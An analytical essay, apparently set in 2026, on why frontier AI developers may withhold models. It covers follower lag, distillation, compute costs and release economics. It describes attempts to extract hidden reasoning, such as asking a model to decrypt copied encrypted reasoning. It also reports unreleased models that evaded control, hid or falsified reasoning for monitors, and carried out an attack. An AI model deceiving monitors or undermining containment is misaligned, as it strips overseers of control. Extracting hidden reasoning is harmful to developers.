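By summer 2026, trailing developers were much closer to the frontier. Fable 5 had held the ECI record for 37 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Cloutier and colleagues report that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their combined agent tests, the kind of overtaking to expect if leading developers are withholding stronger models. They still preferred Fable for their own daily work, and point out that developers can raise public scores by training on tasks that closely resemble the tests. No model had passed Fable 5 on the ECI by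 2 August, though that was only 17 days after K3's launch.

K3 also did much worse in cybersecurity, where the leaders were restricting their models. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it jointly and found in preliminary results that it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder reports that K3 couldn't reach the hardest levels of ExploitBench, although it set a new high for open-weight models.

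The evidence from K3 suggests that Fable 5's level was not a hard limit for coding and other agent work, at least on public tests, but it can't show how much better the leaders' unreleased models were. OpenAI raised the public frontier again with GPT-6 Astra seven weeks later, before other trailing developers had time to confirm the result.

### Adding the release lag

A follower trails the internal frontier by more than these lags, because the leader had the matched model for some time before releasing it. The time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's is the leader's delay in releasing that model plus the follower's lag behind the release.

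As of 16 July 2026, K3 had passed Fable 5 on some agent tests. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5.

37 days + 114 days = 151 days

On these assumptions, Anthropic had a model of roughly K3's level five months before K3 launched, but customers could buy one for only the last 37 days of that period. If K3 had launched four months after Fable 5, which is the more usual lag, the gap would have been nearly eight months.

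The 114 days may be too long, since Fable 5 was a newer model than Mythos Preview and Anthropic could have finished it later. K3 was presumably also ready some time before its launch, so a comparison of what the two companies had in-house would need to subtract Moonshot's release lag, which is unknown but probably shorter. Cloutier and colleagues mention the objection that OpenAI and Anthropic spend more time on safety testing than their Chinese rivals, which makes followers look closer than they are. They reply that long waits before release are not new, citing GPT-4.

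### Do followers depend on distillation?

The earlier estimate that a follower needs 6.4 months to gain 8 ECI points assumed that it progressed independently of the leader. If a third of its progress came from distilling each new leading model and it lost that third, it would need 9.6 months, and a joint plateau could last 3.2 months longer.

There is good evidence that some developers try to distil the leaders' models. OpenAI's models work through a problem in a *chain of thought*, which OpenAI encrypts and hides from users. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, attempts to extract this reasoning began at low volume on 1 July 2026 and reached 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July. In one method, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it. The Tribune's *OpenAI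 says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI wasn't sure that a single actor was behind all of it.

This campaign can't explain much of the capability of Kimi K3, which came out eight days before the spike. Moonshot denied in July that it had made K3 by distillation, and OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful". Even if each of the 16,000 requests had yielded 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the total would have been 160 million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of what leading models used for pretraining in early 2025. That is far too little to replace pretraining, but it could be useful in post-training, where small amounts of good data can have a large effect.

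Other reports suggest that the campaign was not an isolated case. Tom's Hardware cites an Anthropic report that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and recovered hidden reasoning from saved sessions. Punto Informatico's *Distillazione non autorizzata* reports that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of illicit distillation over almost two years. These claims come from the companies that lose business to cheaper rivals and from their government. They are much better evidence of attempts to distil the models than of how much anyone gained.

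An internal OpenAI study measured part of the gain. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how researchers trained two versions of one pretrained "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's programming and defensive security work. One version saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what ordinary users see, including summaries of the reasoning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the version trained on exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both versions had the most computing power OpenAI tested; with less, the version trained on summaries did better.

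The hidden reasoning helps, but less consistently than one might expect from the effort to steal it. The study compares two kinds of distillation, so it can't show how far a follower would get without distillation. However well a company hides the reasoning, followers can still copy customers' ordinary conversations with the model.

Estimates of training compute give indirect evidence that trailing developers benefit from more than the normal improvement in methods. By Epoch AI's figures, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 ECI points lower. If methods improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, an estimate that the MIT researchers discussed below also use, normal progress would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.6 in that time. Distillation could account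 for some of the rest, but so could unusually efficient methods or training towards the benchmarks. The compute figure for GPT-5 is also speculative.

If gating slows followers, the effect should be greatest in hacking, where the leaders restrict their models most. K3's cyber results are weak, but an ordinary lag is enough to explain them. The big jumps in cyber ability came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, less than four months before K3, and the shortest lag AISI reports is four months. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weak results, plausibly because a public model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier few examples to learn from. But OpenAI warns that a student model can pick up offensive skills from a teacher's harmless programming work, so refusals don't stop the transfer completely.

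Open models released from late 2026 on are a better test. AISI cautions that its measured lag can't predict whether they will match the April jumps. OpenAI has made copying harder with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched in November. In its own tests, automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. If trailing developers relied heavily on hidden reasoning, their lag should lengthen during 2027, unless they find another way to get it.

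### Chips, prices and Chinese release controls

A shortage of chips could also stop a follower before it reached the leaders' last release, though by spring 2026 this hadn't kept open-weight developers from getting close. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with less than half the computation OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years earlier. But a follower also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers, and US export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy.

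Once a follower catches up, its lower price gives customers a reason to switch. At advertised rates, AISI's long network test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models on the test, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But leaders that withheld their new models would have to sell their old ones against much cheaper competitors.

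The Chinese government could remove those competitors from other countries' markets. A July 2026 opinion column in Business Standard cites reports that China's Ministry of Commerce had met technology companies to discuss restrictions on their best models, especially export bans. Legal scholars had also discussed a law that might let the government limit frontier systems to domestic release or withhold them from the public altogether. These were only discussions, and Moonshot still planned to publish K3's weights that month.

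If China did limit its best models to domestic release, Chinese customers could still see progress, while customers elsewhere could lose access to new models from the trailing developers most likely to end a plateau. The ban would have to come before a developer published a model's weights, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. Foreign customers would keep the last open models but get no better ones from China. A plateau outside China could then last until Meta, Microsoft or another independent developer surpassed the leaders' last release.

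### Would followers catch up anyway?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will bring cheap and expensive models together even if nobody withholds anything. The three MIT researchers compare a leader whose spending on training grows 3.57 times a year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods that improve by a factor of 2.8, or 3.92 combined. With the leader's extra spending, its effective computing power grows about 14 times a year. By the scaling law, the difference in loss after t years is

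gap = A × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

C₀ is the computing power that both start with, and α is 0.155. With the paper's values, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and shrinks to about 0.09 after ten. By then the leader spends roughly $340 million on a training run, while the meek developer still spends $1,000.

However, the meek developer falls further behind in time. The formula implies that after ten years it has as much effective computing power as the leader had after 5.2, so its lag grows by almost half a year every year. The scores converge only because the leader's later improvements are so small. If the leader withholds its best models instead, the follower catches up with the public models and then passes them, but it may be as far behind the internal frontier as before. In practice, open-weight models have stayed a few months behind, which suggests that their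 developers are raising their budgets, finding better methods or learning from the leaders.

Convergence also depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, proves that scores with a ceiling always converge in the long run under these assumptions. A measure without a ceiling converges only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

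The gap between two models can therefore look small on one measure of a skill and large on another. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.5%. Their per-step accuracy differs by half a percentage point, but the first has an even chance of completing a 69-step task and the second a 138-step task, so the second model's time horizon is twice as long.

An index like the ECI rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power. If diminishing returns were the only factor and the leaders kept increasing their spending faster than the followers, the gap in ECI points should widen. A shrinking gap would need another explanation, such as leaders withholding models, distillation, or faster growth in the followers' budgets.

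Withholding can also weaken the convergence that the MIT group predicts, because the prediction depends on better methods reaching everyone. Fogelson and colleagues accept that leaders may keep some improvements secret, but maintain that measures with a ceiling still converge as long as some progress is shared. Convergence could take much longer, however. If secrecy reduced the meek developer's yearly gain from better methods, from a factor of 2.8 to 1.4, the gap after ten years would be about 0.29 instead of 0.09.

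The argument has little real-world support so far. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were converging with the best models on a knowledge test, but when they compared models by size, the gap seemed constant or growing. They are also unsure whether their formula applies to reinforcement learning and training on synthetic data, which the leading developers now rely on.

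## What do leading developers gain and lose by withholding a model?

A company that withholds its best model gives up sales, and cheaper rivals can match its last release within months. It may still choose to wait if the new model is dangerous or is worth more as a research tool than as a product. Most of the public figures relevant to this choice come from Anthropic, which published its S-1 (the prospectus a company must file before selling shares in the United States) on 26 October 2026. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so outsiders know less about its finances.

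### Why sell the best model?

*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. Third-quarter revenue alone was $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month, according to media reports cited in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* quotes the company's disclosure that model versions released in the six months to 30 September brought in over 80% of the quarter's revenue, which is at least $13.4 billion.

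Anthropic would not have lost all of that by releasing nothing for six months, because a new version of Claude mostly replaces an older one, and many customers would have kept paying for the old version. How many would have stayed depends on what else they could buy and how easily they could switch.

Customers can switch models fairly easily. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that many of Anthropic's customers pay only for what they use, so they can take their work elsewhere without cancelling anything. Toppin advises companies to write their software so they can change models by editing a single setting. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that on Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money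 spent there, so customers had probably moved their cheapest work first.

A company that withholds a leading model for four months may never get to sell it as the best on the market, because no company stays ahead for long. Thirteen models set an ECI record in the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026, one every 53 days on average. OpenAI made ten of them and often beat only its own record, so the lead passed between companies at most five times, or about once every four months. The lead changed faster in the autumn. On the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place in early September, Google took it in October, and Anthropic led again by mid-November.

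Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models and partly to GPT-6 Astra, which impressed people. But Astra was generally available for only the last four weeks of the quarter, and growth of 145% was unlikely to last regardless of what rivals did.

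Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its results. Investors can't easily force it to release a model, though. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the general voting power, and the law requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people and a stated public benefit.

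Anthropic's bills are probably a stronger source of pressure. Since late 2025 it has committed to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that many of these costs are fixed, while most of the revenue depends on use. The company can still afford a short delay. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.7 billion at the end of June, enough to replace all its revenue for nearly two years.

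Users also find faults that a company's own testers miss, and a popular product may help it recruit. But releasing a model could also hurt recruitment, because some employees are afraid of what they are building. Several told Axios that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

### Why keep it back?

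Companies most often cite misuse as their reason for withholding a model. Anthropic told investors that criminals could use its models to develop weapons or attack computer systems, and that people could sue it over harm its models cause (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Withholding its own model would not protect a company from the effects of a competitor's accident. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation.

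A launch can also provoke government action. The US export order of June 2026 came within days of Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and developers might now prefer to attract less attention. Withholding a model also makes distillation harder, because competitors can't buy access to query it.

Withholding a model also frees chips, but selling it brings in money to pay for more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December. Anthropic's monthly revenue would exceed that bill by $2.5 billion. A chip shortage is a good reason to withhold a model only if the company can't rent more capacity in time. This can happen because developers must book much of it years ahead, as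 The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains.

The number of chips Anthropic could free this way is also limited. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces an estimate from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund thinks that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. If so, customers use less than 30%, and turning them all away would increase the power available for research by at most 43% and cost the company all its sales.

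The most valuable use of a withheld model may be to help build the next one. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes Anthropic's disclosure in its amended prospectus that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. But Anthropic's researchers can use a model whether or not it is released to customers. Withholding a model extends a company's lead only by keeping it from rivals and saving staff the work of a launch.

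OpenAI may have had a contractual reason to be vague about its models. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) discuss leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to $100 billion in profits. Microsoft would not share in the benefits of AGI, so declaring it matters a great deal to both companies. Fletcher and Khan suggest that such a threshold may reward delay and ambiguity about capabilities. This seems a better reason for playing down what a model can do than for withholding it, since OpenAI would need sales to reach the threshold.

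### Arrow, and Gilbert and Newbery

Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1960s. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow compared an invention's value to a monopolist who faces no threat of competition with its value to an inventor who supplies a competitive industry.

Suppose customers buy 100 − P units of a product at a price of P dollars. Each unit costs $60 to make with the old method and $10 with a new one. A monopolist using the old method maximizes its profit by selling 20 units at $80 each, which earns it $400. With the new method, it sells 45 units at $55 each and earns $2,025, so the new method is worth $1,625 to it.

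In a competitive industry, firms using the old method sell at $60 and make no profit. An inventor with sole rights to the new method can undercut them at $55 and earn the full $2,025. The invention is worth $400 more to the inventor than to the monopolist, because the monopolist was already earning $400 and the new profits replace the old ones. Economists now call this the *replacement effect*.

A developer with no serious rival would resemble Arrow's monopolist. OpenAI came close to this position in the year after GPT-4, when it worked on cheaper and faster versions and the best public results hardly improved. The replacement effect could explain some of that, although OpenAI's pretraining difficulties may explain it just as well.

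Richard Gilbert and David Newbery added a threat of entry in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). In their model, a monopolist and a newcomer compete for the patent on a substitute product. If the monopolist gets the patent, it keeps the whole market and earns M. If the newcomer gets it, the two compete, and they earn I and E respectively. The monopolist will therefore pay up to M − I for the patent, and the newcomer up to E. The monopolist outbids the newcomer whenever

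M > I + E

A monopolist usually earns more than two competitors would earn combined, because competitors cut each other's prices. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 alone but would earn only 40 if a newcomer used a patent to enter the market and earn 30. The patent is then worth 60 to the monopolist and 30 to the newcomer. The monopolist may buy it just to keep the newcomer out, and never make the product.

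Neither result gives a developer with several close rivals much reason to withhold a model. The replacement effect is weak because withholding a better model protects the old model's profits only until a competitor launches a better one. Pre-emption fails because withholding a model doesn't stop another company from training something similar, whereas a patent stops everyone else from selling the invention.

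Gilbert and Newbery's argument still explains why a leader would spend heavily to reach the next model first. It could also justify withholding a model if being first gave a company a lasting lead, much as a patent does. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" by having its AI improve itself. For a company that believes this, a model's research value could easily exceed its sales revenue.

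### When would waiting pay?

A simple calculation can compare the two. Suppose a company delays a model by m months and loses a growing share of its revenue, s in the first month, 2s in the second, and so on. Its total lost profit is

R × k × s × m(m + 1) ÷ 2

R is monthly revenue, and k is the share that remains after the cost of serving customers. In return, each month of waiting lengthens the company's research lead over its rivals by d months. If a month of lead is worth V, the gain is

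d × m × V

Setting the two equal gives the value of V at which the choice flips:

V = R × k × s × (m + 1) ÷ (2d)

The table uses Anthropic's revenue of $5.6 billion a month. The other inputs are illustrative. The company keeps 70% of revenue after serving costs, which is plausible because OnlyCFO calculates a 55.5% margin for the first half of 2026 even after counting half of research spending as a cost of sales. Each month of waiting extends the company's lead by a quarter of a month. The company also loses another 5% of revenue each month, or another 15% if a rival has a better model on sale.

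| Months withheld | Lead gained | Profit lost, no better rival | A month of lead must be worth | Profit lost, better rival on sale | A month of lead must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 months | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 2 | 0.5 months | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 3 | 0.75 months | $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.7 billion |
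| 6 | 1.5 months | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $12.3 billion | $8.2 billion |

If a month of lead is worth $2 billion and no rival is ahead, a delay of up to about four months pays for itself. The most profitable delay is two months, because the third month costs about $0.6 billion and adds only $0.5 billion. If a rival is already selling a better model, even a one-month delay loses money. These losses would be larger for a company whose sales were still growing by 45% a quarter.

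The answer depends mostly on the value of a lead, which nobody can measure. If a month's lead raised Anthropic's value by 1%, it would be worth $15 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and withholding would pay in every row of the table. A 1% gain might be a reasonable assumption if the first company with self-improving AI pulled ahead for good. Naam doubts that it would, because he estimates that the feedback from AI to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, rivals can catch up.

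A gain of a quarter of a month for each month of waiting is also probably too generous. It would require the withheld model to make the company's research 25% faster than it would be with its rivals' tools. METR's estimates imply that all of Anthropic's AI assistance together had sped up its research by a factor of about 1.6, and its rivals have strong internal models too. If each month of waiting added only a day and a half to the lead, a three-month delay would pay only if a month of lead were worth $7.8 billion, even if no rival were selling a better model.

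A company can avoid much of this trade-off by selling a version with weaker AI research abilities, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The company then keeps most of its customers and gives rivals less help with their research.

### Patel's case that the gap will grow

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (December 2026) that companies following their own interests will withhold more and more. Launching a model takes a lot of work that AI research doesn't need. Staff have to build safeguards, set up secure services with cloud companies, and train the model in general skills such as making slides. A company racing to improve its AI would rather spend that effort on research.

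Patel also expects launches to become unpopular. He thinks AI may start doing some office jobs from beginning to end within a year or two. Each new model could then put another group of people out of work and anger voters and governments. A company could avoid much of that anger by using the model quietly in-house.

Meanwhile, he argues, sales will matter less, because the first company to build superintelligence would earn far more in the long run than it could by selling a little more of today's AI. His evidence is the Situational Awareness letter, which estimates that Anthropic now accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. Even if customers' use had not grown, Anthropic's own use would have had to grow to at least four and a half times its earlier level to produce that change.

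That striking increase rests on an investor's estimate and doesn't show which models Anthropic's staff were using. Patel's argument is also weaker for companies that still need customers to fund their research, such as Anthropic, which has $417 billion in commitments. He expects companies to outgrow that need eventually but doesn't say when. He also doesn't estimate how fast the lag will grow, and that rate determines whether public progress would slow or stop.

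To keep the gap small, Patel proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the model has been on public sale for at least 90 days. He adapted the idea from Amodei's proposal for a waiting period. Companies could add safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. Under this rule, Anthropic could have used Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable was also on sale.

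The rule would take away most of the gain from withholding, because developers could no longer use an unreleased model to speed up their own research. It would also slow progress on the most capable internal models. Regulators would have to decide what counts as building a successor, since almost any use of AI by researchers might contribute to one. They would also need to stop companies from complying by releasing a version so expensive or so limited that few people could use it.

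### Would keeping a model internal make it safer?

An obvious objection to Patel's rule is that some models may be too dangerous to sell. Mills's sources described unreleased models that had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Researchers had no technical solution, and some thought the companies should stop training new models.

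Patel replies that a model too unsafe for the public is even less suitable for building its successor. It could corrupt the next model's training data or leave flaws in the systems meant to contain it. He also thinks a company must solve all the problems of a public release anyway before it can trust a model with that work.

He is right about models that nobody can control. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, so keeping them from customers did not make them safe. Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A withheld model could still be stolen, a risk AI Frontiers warned about.

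Patel's reply is weaker when the concern is misuse. A model that follows instructions faithfully could still be dangerous if someone used it to build a biological weapon. A company can vet and monitor a few thousand employees much more closely than millions of customers, so it could reasonably keep such a model internal until its safeguards improved, and even use it for research in the meantime.

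AdamYedidia found the essay persuasive overall but was less convinced that 90 days on the market without incident would be much evidence that a model was safe to use for building its successor. One reason for doubt is that customers rarely give a model the chance to interfere with an AI company's training runs, so a model that caused them no trouble could still cause trouble inside the company.

### Does talk of danger protect market position?

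Critics suspect that companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make them look powerful. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, complains that Anthropic presented Mythos as too dangerous for the public, then added some safeguards and sold it to anyone who would pay. He compares this with 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote that announcement.

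The history is a good reason for scepticism, but it doesn't establish the company's motive, because a company that took the danger seriously would also reduce Fable 5's hacking abilities before selling it.

The losses a company accepts are better evidence, because a company that talked about danger only as marketing would avoid restrictions that hurt it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic delayed pretraining a recent model for the sake of security while it was racing to meet demand. That delay is hard to explain as advertising, since the model didn't exist yet. It would be even stronger evidence if Anthropic had disclosed how long the delay lasted and what the company lost by it.

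Warnings in a prospectus are much weaker evidence. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", but companies selling shares list even unlikely risks, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow its development only if the whole industry does. An industry-wide agreement to slow down would suit a leading company that wanted to keep its position. It would also suit one that was sincerely worried and expected less careful rivals to overtake it if it slowed down alone.

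Share prices provide little evidence about whether developers gain from talk of dangerous models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time on 24 November, in premarket trading on the day of the Axios report. A rise would have been more likely if investors treated such talk as good news, but share prices move for many reasons, and this was only one morning's trading.

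Talk of danger can also help a company commercially when the danger is real, as it apparently was with Astra's hacking abilities.

### What if the plateau came first?

Toppin argues that the plateau leads to the restrictions, rather than the other way around. In his account, progress slows first, and cheaper models catch up. The leading companies can then no longer charge enough to recover their investment, so they try to keep customers by restricting access, removing technical controls, and making it harder to switch to a competitor.

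Some events in 2026 are consistent with this. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and that Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. According to Morningstar data in the same report, the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. Anthropic also warned investors that the differences between advanced models might narrow.

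However, the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, at the start of a quarter in which its revenue more than doubled and it made its first operating profit. OnlyCFO calculates that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure per dollar of revenue fell by 81% between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. These results are inconsistent with a loss of pricing power. Growth slowed only in the third quarter, after the main restrictions of the spring. The ECI was also rising quickly that spring, which contradicts the claim that a technical plateau started the process.

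Toppin's account explains some restrictions better than others. A company whose product no longer stands out would have good reason to make its software incompatible with competitors' software or to hide the probabilities behind a model's answers, which some customers use in their own systems. It would have little reason to withhold a better model, because selling that model would make its product stand out again.

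### What evidence would show motive?

Companies often have several motives at once, but they imply different behaviour inside the company and different reasons for ending the delay.

| Main motive | Use of the model inside the company | What would end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of misuse | Continues, with checks on staff | Safeguards that refuse harmful requests reliably |
| Fear of losing control | Stops or falls sharply | Better containment and monitoring |
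| Longer research lead | Grows, especially in AI research | A successor, or a rival's equally good model |
| Shortage of chips | Limited by running costs | New capacity or a cheaper version |
| Market position | Continues | A rival's launch, or a good moment to sell |

OpenAI's pause in September covered internal use as well as training, which is much more consistent with a fear of losing control than with an attempt to gain a research lead. The growing use of Claude by Anthropic's staff is consistent with several motives, since they would use a good model more whatever the reason for withholding it.

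A company that releases a model soon after a rival's launch seems to have a commercial motive, but the timing is also consistent with caution, because a second model adds less danger once an equally dangerous one is on sale.

Internal documents would be the best evidence, especially those staff wrote before the decision. They could show whether the company had set its safety criteria before it tested the model, and whether executives discussed lost sales, chips or competitors when they decided to wait. The subscribers' lawsuit against four AI companies could reveal some of these documents if it gets far enough.

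Outsiders could also judge a company's motive by which models it withholds. A company worried mainly about misuse would withhold the models that are best at hacking or biology, while one seeking a research lead would withhold those that are best at AI research, even if they were no more dangerous than models already on sale. When developers gave a reason for withholding a model in 2026, it was usually the risk of hacking, and no company has admitted to withholding a harmless model for its research value.
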